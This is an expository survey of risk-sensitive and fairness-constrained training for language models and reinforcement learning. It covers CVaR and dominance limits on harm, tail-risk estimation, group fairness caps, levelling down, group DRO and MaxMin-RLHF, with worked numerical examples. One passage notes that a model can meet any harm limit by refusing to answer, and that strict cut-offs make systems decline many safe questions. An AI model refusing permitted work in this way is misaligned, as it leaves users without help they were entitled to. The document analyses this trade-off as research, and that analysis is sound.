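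Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen risk measure falls by at least κ minus the weighted total of any gaps in the wrong direction. They write that these gaps typically approach zero as training finishes. This is plausible, because a very harmful answer exceeds every contributing quantile and earns no bonus, so training discourages it. But the training method only tends to close the gaps, and the constraint doesn't require it to. To guarantee dominance, a developer would have to require these gaps to be zero.

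Even true dominance only guarantees that the new model is at least as safe as the reference model at each quantile. The cost model rated only 55 percent of the reference model's answers as safe, so this is a weak guarantee for the most harmful answers.

### RAD's test results

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with Safe RLHF and with seven versions of RAD, three times each. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model classified as safe, and how each version of RAD compared with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful.

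| Method | Safe answers | HarmBench: wins / ties / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, value at risk | 88% | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| RAD, CVaR (worst tenth) | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
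| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

The version with equal weights was no safer than Safe RLHF, as the algebra would suggest. The CVaR version reduced unsafe answers from 7 to 3 percent. It had a lower cost than Safe RLHF in the worst tenth of answers but a higher average cost, so the two goals can conflict in practice as well as in theory. Its answers were also less helpful by the reward model's scores. The power, exponential and Wang versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

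The HarmBench results are weaker evidence for CVaR. CVaR's win and loss rates differ by less than four points, while each varied by about seven points between runs. The power and exponential versions have clearer leads. The safety percentages come from the cost model used in training, so the scores may have improved more than the answers did.

A later method from Chittepu and colleagues, the one that treats λ as a shadow price for harm, goes back to limiting expected cost.

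### Worst answers, worst days and most exposed people

The three policies in the running example have the same expected harm, so they are a useful test of CVaR. The result depends on which distribution the developer takes the tail from.

| CVaR for the worst 5 percent | Even policy | Few-users policy | Rare-day policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harms in a day, across days | 3.5 | 3.3 | 20 |
| Individual daily risk, across users | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
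| Harm to one user on one day, all user-days pooled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first row covers the worst 5 percent of days. Under the even policy, 1.9 percent of days have four or more harms, and days with three make up the rest of the tail. The few-users policy has slightly fewer very bad days, so its CVaR is slightly lower. Under the rare-day policy, the tail includes the one day in 1,000 on which everyone suffers harm, so the CVaR is 0.001 × 1,000 / 0.05 = 20. A CVaR limit of 4 would rule out the rare-day policy but allow the few-users policy.

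A chance limit on the same daily totals can have the opposite effect. The probability of more than three harms in a day is 1.9 percent under the even policy, 1.3 percent under the few-users policy and 0.1 percent under the rare-day policy. The rare-day policy therefore looks safest, and the developer would have to set the allowed probability below 1 in 1,000 to rule it out.

The second row ranks people instead of days. The worst-placed 5 percent are 50 users. Under the few-users policy, ten of them have a risk of 0.1 and forty have none, which averages 0.02. Under the other two policies, everyone's risk is 0.001. A limit of 0.002 would rule out the few-users policy and allow the rare-day policy. (Training for the worst-off group uses the same mathematics, with a subpopulation as the tail.)

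In the third row, each case is one user on one day, and the harm is either 0 or 1. Under each of the three policies, the harm is 1 in one case out of 1,000. The distributions are therefore identical, and no chance limit, spectral measure or dominance test applied to them could distinguish the policies. When harm occurs in less than 5 percent of cases, CVaR here is 20 times the average, so limiting it is equivalent to limiting the average.

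RAD pools the costs of all prompts and answers into one distribution. Because the costs vary in size, the distribution shows whether harms are many and mild or few and severe, but not who suffers them. Suppose one user's cost falls from 10 to 4 and another's rises from 5 to 9. Sorted by size, the costs go from 5 and 10 to 4 and 9, so the new policy dominates the old one even though the second user is much worse off.

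Liu and colleagues instead calculate CVaR over the possible answers to each prompt and then average the results over prompts. This gives weight to rare bad answers to any one prompt, but very safe answers to one prompt can still make up for harmful answers to another.

A limit that applied in every state would rule out the few-users policy if the system could recognise the ten exposed users, and the rare-day policy if it could recognise the dangerous day in advance. If it could recognise neither, the differences would count as chance and both policies would pass.

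The developer also has to choose the size of the tail. In the earlier example of a shared fault, one day in 100 is bad, and about 100 of the 1,000 users suffer harm that day. CVaR for the worst 5 percent of days is 20 harmed users, the same as for the rare-day policy, because in both cases all the harm falls inside the tail. For the worst 0.1 percent of days, CVaR is about 117 for the shared fault and 1,000 for the rare-day policy.

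Only the even policy would meet both a limit of 4 on the daily total and a limit of 0.002 on individual risk. The American launch rules described earlier similarly have separate provisions for individual risk and for high-consequence events. To apply the individual limit to a chatbot, the developer would again need to know which conversations belong to the same person.

### The difficulty of measuring a tail

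By definition, few cases fall in the tail of a distribution. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, choosing the most likely word at every step, 1.6 percent of its answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74.0 percent of the questions received at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6 percent rate with single answers but reached 63.9 percent with 10,000, so a test with one answer per question would have missed the difference between the two models.

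Small changes in wording can also change the risk of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model rephrase each question 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rephrasing raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. A limit that holds for the tested wording may therefore fail for a user who words the same question differently.

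Angell and colleagues reduce the amount of sampling by steering a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sampling from the copy, and weighting each answer by how likely the original model is to give it relative to the copy. Their estimates match those from brute-force sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test and can predict failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries.

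These techniques estimate rare answers, but rare bad days are harder to estimate. Under the rare-day policy, a developer would have to wait about eight years for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad day. Until one occurs, CVaR calculated from the record is zero, which makes this policy look better than the other two. The table's figure of 20 relies on knowing the policy's probabilities. A developer who doesn't know them could get such a figure only by modelling faults that affect many users at once.

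### Caution and the cost model

A model can meet any limit on harmful answers by refusing to answer. Chen and colleagues count a refusal as zero harm, and they warn against needlessly strict limits. Ji and colleagues found a milder form of the problem when they adapted an older method called ARGS to their safety budget. The adapted method could produce safe answers, but most were very short, and they scored poorly for helpfulness.

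Liu and colleagues' experiments illustrate this trade-off. They trained Pythia-70M, a tiny model, to write positive film reviews, scored from 0 to 1. Training on the worst tenth of reviews instead of the worst nine tenths raised the average score of the worst fifth from 0.29 to 0.66. The average over the worst four fifths fell from 0.89 to 0.79, but results varied by about 0.25 between runs, so the size of that loss is uncertain. On a task scored only for harmlessness, training on the worst tenth improved both averages, but any loss of helpfulness would not have affected the score.

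Liu and colleagues respond by training one model with an adjustable setting for the size of the tail, so an operator can choose more caution for medical advice than for creative writing. The operator must still decide which uses should get the stricter setting.

All of these limits also depend on the accuracy of the cost model. HC-RLHF and RAD train theirs on pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled by which is more harmful. Adding 10 to the cost of every answer to one prompt would leave all those comparisons unchanged, so the training data don't determine how the harms of different prompts compare. But a pooled tail relies on that comparison because it ranks answers from all prompts together, and CVaR also averages the sizes of their costs.

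The tail of highest cost scores contains both truly harmful answers and answers whose harm the model overestimates, such as the advice to call a locksmith that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as harmful. A harmful answer with a low score never enters the tail, so even a very strict limit doesn't prevent it.

Chen and colleagues offer a partial remedy. For each prompt in a calibration set, the language model writes several answers, and people rate how harmful they are. The researchers then find the loosest cut-off on the machine score at which an upper confidence bound on the human-rated CVaR stays within the limit. The system then gives any answer that scores below that cut-off, or declines if there is none. If enough prompts are rated and later prompts come from the same population, the guarantee holds however badly the machine scores match human judgement. But if the scores are poor, only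 a strict cut-off will meet the limit, and the system will refuse many questions it could have answered safely.

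## Equal-treatment limits for groups in reinforcement learning

An equal-treatment limit for groups requires less information than a cap on each person's risk. The developer needs a label for each user, such as age band, language or state of health, and an estimate of how the system treats people with that label. Researchers have developed such limits for reinforcement learning, mostly with lending and college admissions in mind. A group limit can keep the harm from falling entirely on one group, but the outcome depends heavily on what the developer chooses to make equal.

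### The gap between two groups

Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, give the basic form. They write J for a group's expected return, which is the total reward that one of its members can expect over a complete run, and require

|J_i − J_j| ≤ ε for every pair of groups i and j

The tolerance ε is the largest gap the developer will accept. The algorithm looks for the policy within this limit that is best for the decision-maker, whose reward may differ from the groups' own. In the lending example, the bank's reward is its profit, while an applicant's reward is getting a loan.

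The absolute value stands for two ordinary limits, one in each direction, and both involve only expectations. If the developer knows how the environment behaves, linear programming can therefore find the best policy. Usually the system has to learn this as it goes, and it could treat real applicants unfairly in the meantime. Satija and colleagues' algorithm avoids this as follows:

1. It starts with a policy that is already fair with some margin to spare, such as lending to everyone.
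2. It estimates each group's return from the data so far, with a margin of error.
3. For each pair of groups, it takes the highest plausible return for one and the lowest plausible return for the other. It keeps only the policies whose gap stays within ε even then.
4. It runs whichever of these looks most promising for the decision-maker, collects more data and repeats. If the estimates are still too rough, it goes back to the starting policy.

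With high probability, the algorithm never runs a policy that breaks the equal-treatment limit. In a lending simulation, it almost never broke the limit. A simpler version that treated its estimates as exact lost very little profit while learning but often broke the limit.

### Equal returns and unequal harm

The starting policy in the lending example, which lends to everyone, shows that equal returns can come with unequal harm. Both groups get the same return because the return counts loans, but a borrower who defaults ends up with a worse credit score. In the simulation in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024), applicants with the lowest of three credit scores repay 25 percent of the time, and those with the highest repay 75 percent. If one group consisted entirely of the lowest scorers and the other of the highest, 100 loans to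 each would produce 75 defaults in the first group and 25 in the second.

The two-group example has the same problem. Under an average limit of 0.2 expected harms, all ten vulnerable users get the permissive answer and none of the ninety ordinary users do. If the developer keeps that limit but also requires equal treatment of the two groups, there are at least three things it could equalise.

| What is equal | Permissive answers, ordinary / vulnerable | Ordinary user's risk | Vulnerable user's risk | Total reward |
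|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average limit only) | 0% / 100% | 0 | 0.02 | 40 |
| Share of permissive answers | 18% / 18% | 0.0018 | 0.0036 | 23.6 |
| Reward per user | 21% / 5% | 0.0021 | 0.0011 | 21.1 |
| Harm per user | 20% / 10% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 22 |

Only a limit on harm itself gives both groups the same risk. If the limit instead requires equal shares of permissive answers, vulnerable users face twice the risk of ordinary users, just as they would if the system could not tell the groups apart. If it requires equal rewards, vulnerable users face half the risk of ordinary users. A permissive answer gives a vulnerable user four times the reward, so the vulnerable group needs only a quarter as many, though each is twice as dangerous to them.

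If vulnerable users' risk may exceed ordinary users' by up to ε, the best total reward is 22 + 900ε until ε reaches 0.02, where the equality limit stops having any effect. Up to that point, each extra 0.001 of permitted gap raises the best total reward by 0.9 units.

An equality limit can't replace the harm budget, though. A policy that always gives ordinary users the permissive answer, and gives it to vulnerable users half the time, would expose both groups to the same risk of 0.01, which is five times the permitted harm.

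### A cap for every group, and for every combination of groups

A developer can also cap each group's expected harm separately:

E[C | group g] ≤ d_g for every group g

In the two-group example, setting both caps at 0.002 produces the same policy as requiring equal harm. The caps can also differ, and a group can meet its own cap regardless of how much harm the other groups face.

Caps on the average risk to broad groups can miss harm concentrated where those groups overlap. Suppose half of a system's users are young and half are old, and half of each age group write in English and half in Swahili. If young English speakers and old Swahili speakers face a 0.004 risk of harm and the rest face none, the average risk is 0.002 for the young, the old, English speakers and Swahili speakers alike. Checks by age or language alone would pass, even though half the users bear all the risk.

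Checking every combination quickly becomes unmanageable, because ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 combinations. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, handle them without listing them all. They set a floor under each group's reward, which is the mirror image of a cap on its harm, and treat the problem as a game between a learner and a regulator:

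1. The regulator finds the group furthest below its floor and puts a fixed weight on it. If every group is above its floor, the weight is zero.
2. The learner solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which reward for that group counts extra.
3. They repeat this many times, and the final policy is a random mixture of the learner's policies from all the rounds.

The regulator only has to find the worst-treated group, which is a single search problem. Eaton and colleagues prove that, when groups are defined by combinations of labels, the number of rounds grows manageably with the number of labels instead of doubling with each one. The proof assumes that both the search problem and the ordinary learning problem can be solved efficiently.

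The experiment is much smaller in scope than the theory. A learner moves around a small network whose points are divided into three groups by how many links they have. Each step earns 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the group. Without floors, the best policy is to go to a well-connected point and stay there, which earns 0.3 a step for that group and nothing for the other two. With a floor of 0.04 for each group, the algorithm met all three floors within a few rounds. By my arithmetic, the floors reduce the reward by at least a third, because the learner has to spend 40 percent of its steps in the lowest-earning group and 20 percent in the middle one, which leaves an average of at most 0.20 a step.

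The experiment uses three groups that do not overlap and a simpler algorithm that is not guaranteed to converge quickly. The evidence for handling thousands of overlapping groups therefore comes only from the proof.

Each floor holds on average over the mixture of policies, so a policy that treats a group well can offset another that treats it badly. Eaton and colleagues address this by counting shortfalls but giving no credit for surpluses, which is the same idea as RePO's rectified cost.

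Even with an efficient algorithm, a developer has to measure the harm to each group. To be 95 percent confident that a group's risk per answer is below 0.002, the developer needs about 1,500 answers to that group with no harm. Covering 1,024 combinations would take at least 1.5 million answers, and the rarest combinations would take longest to reach 1,500.

### Equality at every step

A limit on total return over a run can hide large inequalities along the way. A bank could lend only to one group for four rounds and only to the other for the next four, and the totals would match. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, developed an early method that rules this out by requiring equality in each round h:

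P(approve in round h | group A) = P(approve in round h | group B)

A second version compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. During learning, the method allows small gaps, which shrink as data accumulate.

Deng and colleagues tested their method on simulated lending over eight rounds. They took the initial credit scores from American FICO data on Black and non-Hispanic White borrowers, and deliberately gave the lender different gains and losses for the two groups. They compared their method with a policy that had no fairness limit and another that was penalized for the squared gap in approval rates. For a given reward to the lender, their method had smaller gaps than either. But they averaged the gap over all eight rounds, so one very unequal round could be hard to see.

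Equality in each round is also a poor predictor of where people end up. Two groups with the same approval rate can have very different credit scores after eight rounds if one defaults more often or suffers more from a rejection.

### Equality across tasks

A chatbot could treat two groups equally overall but give one of them worse advice about medication and better help with homework. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, therefore apply the limit to each task m separately:

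|J_i,m − J_j,m| ≤ ε for every pair of groups and every task m

They first tested this on RiverSwim, a standard toy problem in which a swimmer moves along a row of seven positions. The two groups face different currents. One task rewards reaching the far end, and the other rewards passing the third position. When Satija and colleagues' algorithm was trained to be fair on the first task, it was about as fair as the new method on that task but badly violated the fairness limit on the second, even though both tasks involve swimming in the same direction.

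The larger experiments used simulated robots that had to run forwards and backwards, with three backward runs for every forward one. Different robot bodies represented the social groups. Song and colleagues adapted the older algorithm as a baseline by alternating its fairness limit between the two tasks, which is a fairer comparison than leaving one task unconstrained. The table shows the larger of the two tasks' fairness violations, in units of return, with standard errors.

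| Pair of groups | Alternating limit | Limit on both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ant and Humanoid | 406 ± 16 | 336 ± 13 |
| Hopper and Humanoid | 469 ± 33 | 238 ± 30 |
| Hopper and Half-Cheetah in strong gravity | 856 ± 114 | 589 ± 81 |
| Half-Cheetah, normal and in strong gravity | 310 ± 72 | 219 ± 48 |
| Half-Cheetah, normal and with big feet | 392 ± 44 | 166 ± 30 |
| Hopper and Half-Cheetah with high friction | 805 ± 105 | 488 ± 78 |

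The violation fell by 17 to 58 percent across the six pairs but remained substantial in each. For the Half-Cheetah in normal and strong gravity, the difference is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. Results from robots with different feet are also weak evidence about people with different needs.

### Group limits in language models

Song and colleagues suggest that language models need such limits because training prompts come mostly from majority groups. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (FARO; Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit to the reward model, which must match human preferences about equally well for every group. A Lagrange multiplier penalises any gap that is too large, just as λ penalises harm.

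FARO compares each group with one reference group instead of comparing every pair, which saves computation. For 1,024 groups, this reduces more than 500,000 comparisons to 1,023. It also loosens the guarantee, because two groups that each differ from the reference by the permitted amount can differ from each other by up to twice that amount.

An equal-treatment limit can reduce the kind of inequality it specifies, but developers can't count on it to reduce other kinds. On American census data about employment, FARO reduced the gap in average predictions between groups from 0.037 to 0.007, with no loss of accuracy. The gap between groups among cases with the same outcome barely changed, from 0.112 to 0.111. A version of FARO designed to reduce that second gap lowered it to 0.073.

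Choi and colleagues also prove that a fairer reward model leads to a fairer language model after training. But a reward model that is equally accurate for two groups could still make mistakes that are trivial for one and dangerous for the other.

### Levelling down

The best-known objection to equality limits, called levelling down, is that a system can meet them by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell have raised it against fair machine learning in general. For example, if ordinary users face a risk of 0.001 and vulnerable users face a risk of 0.002 that nobody knows how to reduce, a system could meet an equality limit by raising the ordinary users' risk to 0.002.

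Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their method can penalise the better-off group. In one experiment, small and large robots had to reach a goal in a maze, and only the small ones could fit through a shortcut. With a tight fairness limit, the algorithms held back the small robots' learning until the large ones could reach the goal reliably.

Levelling down was unavoidable there because each group had its own policy and the decision-maker had the same goals as the groups. Without a fairness limit, the best policies would already give each group its highest possible return, so the only way to close a remaining gap is to lower the better-off group's return.

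Blandin and Kash found a worse outcome in a two-round lending simulation. The disadvantaged group's credit scores fell even when its members repaid, because repaying exhausted their savings. An equality limit on the scores of qualified applicants led the lender to make bad decisions about the advantaged group to lower its scores. Both groups ended up with lower scores than under a policy that only maximised profit, and the overall gap between them did not shrink.

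Their reply is to reward three things at once: the lender's profit, the sum of the two groups' scores, and a smaller gap between them. If the last two have the same weight w, and the groups' scores are a and b, the social part of the reward is in essence

w × (a + b) − w × |a − b| = 2w × min(a, b)

Lowering the better-off group's score gains nothing, because only the lower score counts. Blandin and Kash prove that, with these weights, the disadvantaged group never does worse than under pure profit maximisation. The advantaged group can do worse, but only if the disadvantaged group gains. In the same simulation, several versions of this reward raised both groups' scores and gave up less profit than a worst-group objective that did not include profit.

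*Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its goal as a special case of fairness in which the best-performing group members cannot be made worse off.

A cap on each group's harm is a simpler way to avoid the problem. With a cap of 0.002 for each group, the risks of 0.001 and 0.002 already pass, so there is no reason to raise either. The cap leaves the gap between the groups in place, so it will not satisfy anyone who thinks equality matters for its own sake.

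The levelling-down objection is also weaker when groups share a harm budget. In the two-group example, replacing the average limit with an equal-harm limit cuts the vulnerable users' risk by 90% and frees most of the budget for ordinary users, who now get some permissive answers. The change is redistribution rather than levelling down, although the vulnerable users lose most of the frank answers they valued.

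### Groups that nobody has recorded

All of these methods need to know who belongs to which group. Often the developer doesn't know, and privacy or discrimination law may restrict asking. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk et al., 2024) notes that simply removing group labels from the system's inputs is largely ineffective.

One reply is to infer the labels, and Choi and colleagues allow for doing this with a separate classifier or a language model that guesses the relevant attributes from the prompt. Vulnerable users whom the classifier misses are then at risk. Suppose it recognises eight of the ten vulnerable users and labels the other two ordinary. Under the equal-harm policy, those two get the permissive answer 20 percent of the time and face a risk of 0.004, twice what the developer intended. An audit that used the same labels would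 barely show this, because the average risk in the group labelled ordinary would be 0.00204.

Labels can also go out of date. Satija and colleagues assume that group membership stays fixed during a run, and Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues assume it stays fixed throughout training. These assumptions are reasonable for ethnicity but not for a mental health crisis, which can begin halfway through a conversation. Some worst-group objectives need no labels, which is one of their main advantages.

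### Concentration inside a group that passes

A group's expected harm is an average, so a group limit can have the same weakness as a limit on the average across all users. In the two-group example, the developer could always give the permissive answer to one vulnerable user and eighteen ordinary ones, and never to anyone else. Both groups would average a risk of exactly 0.002, and the total reward would still be 22. But those 19 people would bear all the harm, and the vulnerable user would face the same 0.02 risk as under the average limit.

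The system has an incentive to do this whenever it can identify which members of a group gain most from a permissive answer relative to the harm. Smaller groups leave less room for it. If every person is a separate group, the limits become a cap on each person's risk, which requires keeping records for each person.

Another approach limits how much treatment can differ between similar people. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) calculates how much this limit reduces reward in one-off decisions between two options. A number L caps how quickly the chance of choosing an option can change as people's characteristics change. At L = 0, that chance is the same for everyone. Once L is large enough, the lost reward is roughly proportional to 1/L², so halving L roughly quadruples the loss.

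Requiring similar treatment for people who are close on a chosen measure would prevent the system from singling out one of ten nearly identical patients. It would offer less protection to someone with unusual characteristics, because people who are far apart on that measure can still get very different treatment.

*Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* proposes comparing whole distributions instead of averages for people with similar starting profiles. This could also help, but only if the distributions show each person's risk, because pooled outcomes do not show who bears it.

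### Different baseline risks

Some groups are in more danger than others whatever the system does. Suppose even the safe answer carries a risk of 0.005 for a vulnerable user, who may be too ill to wait for a doctor, and no risk for an ordinary one. Equal risk would mean a risk of at least 0.005 for each of the 100 users, or at least 0.5 expected harms in total. No policy could both equalize risk and stay within a budget of 0.2 expected harms.

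The developer could instead equalise the added risk, meaning the risk beyond that of the safe answer. The safe answers alone would account for 0.05 expected harms, which leaves 0.15 to divide among the users, or 0.0015 each. FARO has a related option that compares groups only among people who share an attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age.

Both replies depend on which differences the system may take as given. An illness existed before the conversation began. But if the safe answer is riskier in Swahili because the developer collected too little Swahili text, subtracting that risk would excuse the developer's neglect. I would treat a baseline as given only if the developer could not have lowered it with reasonable effort.

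### Decisions that change the population

A limit that looks fair today can make the groups less equal later. In lending, approving more people from a disadvantaged group helps those who repay but lowers the credit scores of those who default. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) builds on earlier research which found that repeatedly enforcing equal approval rates could leave a group no better off or widen the gap, sometimes with worse results than maximising profit.

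Jabbari and Wang therefore limit the gap between the groups' average scores after each decision has had its effect. They define the price of fairness as the largest share of the lender's profit that the limit could destroy:

price of fairness = the maximum, over all cases, of 1 − (best profit with the limit / best profit without it)

For a single round, the price of fairness approaches 100 percent as the permitted gap approaches zero. This can happen even if the two groups start with almost identical scores. Over many rounds, the lender can do much better by making loans that lose money at first but are likely to raise the borrowers' scores. Jabbari and Wang prove that simple policies of this kind have a low price of fairness, and test them on simulated and real credit data.

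The proof covers the worst case, so it shows only that a near-total loss in one round is possible. The more encouraging result also relies on favourable conditions. In the main model, the lender never expects to profit from a loan that is likely to lower the borrower's score. A chatbot company may well profit from conversations that make a user more dependent, and the conflict between investing in users' welfare and maximising revenue would then last longer.

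People can also stop using a system. Song and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a language model improves most for majority groups, attracts more of their members, and then learns from their new prompts. A limit on the gap between current users would not necessarily reveal this. If the vulnerable users who fared worst leave, the average for those who remain improves, and the system may pass its fairness test because it has driven them away.

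## Training for the worst-off group

A limit on the gap between groups can push a system to hold back the better-off group, but a worst-group objective gives it no reason to, because training improves the result of whichever group currently does worst. Blandin and Kash, for example, built a reward around the lower of two groups' credit scores, so reducing the higher score doesn't increase the reward. The general method is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the least favourable population it might face instead of the average one.

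### The least favourable population

Training normally minimises the average loss, where the loss is a number for how badly the model does on one example. DRO takes a set of possible populations and minimises the average loss in the worst of them:

minimise, over models, the maximum of E_Q[loss] over all populations Q in the set

If every training example has a group label, the set can contain every mixture of the groups, in any proportions. No mixture has a higher average loss than its worst-off group, so the problem becomes

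minimise, over models, the maximum of E[loss | group g] over all groups g

This version is group DRO. The usual algorithm gives each group a weight and repeats three steps:

1. It estimates each group's loss under the current model.
2. It multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.
3. It updates the model to reduce the weighted loss.

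*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes training for the worst-off group as a game in which one player chooses the model and the other chooses how much weight each group gets. For m groups and an error of ε, the best known methods need a number of examples roughly proportional to m log m / ε². Going from 10 groups to 1,000 at the same error therefore requires about 300 times as many examples.

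The result also depends on what the loss measures. In the two-group example, minimising only the higher group's risk gives everyone the safe answer, which removes all the harm and all the reward. If the developer also requires a total reward of 22, both groups have a risk of 0.002, as under the equal-harm limit. If the developer instead maximises the lower group's reward within the budget of 0.2 expected harms, the result is the same as under the equal-reward limit.

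### Group DRO on photographs and text

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on data with misleading patterns. In one set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network correctly classified 97.3 percent of new images overall, but only 60.0 percent of those in its worst group.

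At first, group DRO helped little or not at all on two of the three tasks. On photographs of celebrities, it left worst-group accuracy at 41.1 percent. The networks were large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, so the failures appeared only on new images. Every group's training loss was close to zero, so changing the groups' weights had little effect.

When the researchers stopped training early, the networks could no longer fit all the training data, and the weights began to matter. The table compares networks trained with group DRO and stopped early to standard networks that were fully trained.

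| Task | Worst group: standard / group DRO | Average: standard / group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 60.0% / 86.0% | 97.3% / 93.2% |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 41.1% / 88.3% | 94.8% / 91.8% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 65.7% / 77.7% | 82.5% / 81.4% |

Accuracy for the worst-off group rose by 12 to 47 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4. The average fell so little because the standard networks were relying on a shortcut, such as the background of a photograph, and a model can learn to avoid a shortcut without doing much worse for everyone else. The trade-off is harder when groups share a fixed harm budget, because a gain for one group leaves less for the others.

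### The worst subpopulation of a given size

A developer without group labels can try to protect every group that makes up at least a fraction α of users, whatever its members have in common. Among all such groups, the one with the highest average loss consists of the people with the highest losses, because replacing any of them with someone else could only lower the average. Its average loss is therefore the CVaR across people, meaning the average within the worst fraction α:

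the maximum of E[loss | group G] over all groups G with a share of at least α = CVaR of the loss at α

In DRO terms, the set contains every reweighting of the population that multiplies no one's weight by more than 1/α. In the two-group example under the average limit, the average risk is 0.02 for the worst-off tenth of users, 0.01 for the worst-off fifth, and 0.002 for everyone.

*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) credits Williamson and Menon with proposing CVaR as a notion of fairness in 2019. CVaR is attractive because it lets a developer control the upper tail of losses across individuals without knowing anyone's sensitive characteristics, as *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) explains. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020), Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong found that a related procedure produced models that did well on unseen subpopulations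 in several tasks, including predicting whether people would reoffend.

The size α still matters. *Just Train Twice* (2021) notes that CVaR is an upper bound on the worst group's loss when α is close to the size of the smallest group. If α is much larger than a group, that group's loss can exceed the CVaR. A much smaller α makes the bound loose, and training may concentrate on a few extreme cases.

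Conversely, a developer can ask how small a subpopulation can be before its average loss becomes unacceptable. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) proposes this size as a certificate of robustness. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.01, the average limit in the two-group example has a certificate of 20 percent. Any fifth of the users has an acceptable average risk, but the ten vulnerable users, who make up only a tenth of the total, do not.

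### When badly served users leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies a system that retrains on data from whoever still uses it. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Small random differences led a few more people in one group to stop using the system. Ordinary training then favoured the other group, and after 500 rounds the first group had almost no users left.

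Their remedy considers every population within a set distance of the current one. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared change in people's relative weights:

distance = E[(new weight / old weight − 1)²]

To cover a group with a share of α, they use a distance of (1/α − 1)², or 81 for a tenth of the population. (A distance of 1/α − 1, or 9, is already enough, because moving all the weight onto that group multiplies nobody's weight by more than 1/α.) In practice, the algorithm minimises

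E[max(loss − η, 0)²]

for a threshold η. Losses below the threshold drop out, as with CVaR, but the square gives extra weight to the largest ones. In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80 percent where ordinary training became unstable.

The researchers also built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to retype ten tweets each, rate the system and say whether they would keep using it, then used the answers to simulate repeated retraining. For the African-American English tweets, the robust version raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of workers who would keep using the system from 70 to 85 percent. Results for the Standard American English tweets were only slightly worse. The workers were assigned a dialect to type, so the results may differ for people who use that dialect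 every day.

Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their method for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. The "minority" it finds is a set of high-loss cases, which may not match the people historical bias has disadvantaged.

### One reward model for two groups

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually fits one reward model to everyone's judgements. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this model learns an average of different groups' preferences, weighted by how much feedback each group gives. If 90 percent of the feedback favours long answers and 10 percent favours short ones, the model learns that long answers are usually better, and training then produces long answers for everybody.

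They prove a lower bound on the distance between the shared reward model's parameters and the ones that would fit a particular group:

distance ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is the maximum size of the features that describe an answer. The unavoidable error grows as the group gets smaller and more distinctive, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. The theorem applies to a reward model that receives no information about who is asking. If the prompt identifies the group, a single model could learn to give each group what it prefers.

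In an experiment with preferences simulated by GPT-4, a reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4 percent accuracy when the two groups were equally large. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second group fell to 42 percent, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first group rose from 66.8 to 71.6 percent.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group and trains one language model to

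maximise the minimum, over groups u, of E[reward for group u] − β × KL

The KL term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The developer chooses the number of groups but doesn't have to know which annotators belong to each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats. It then trains the language model, optimizing at each step for the group with the lowest current reward.

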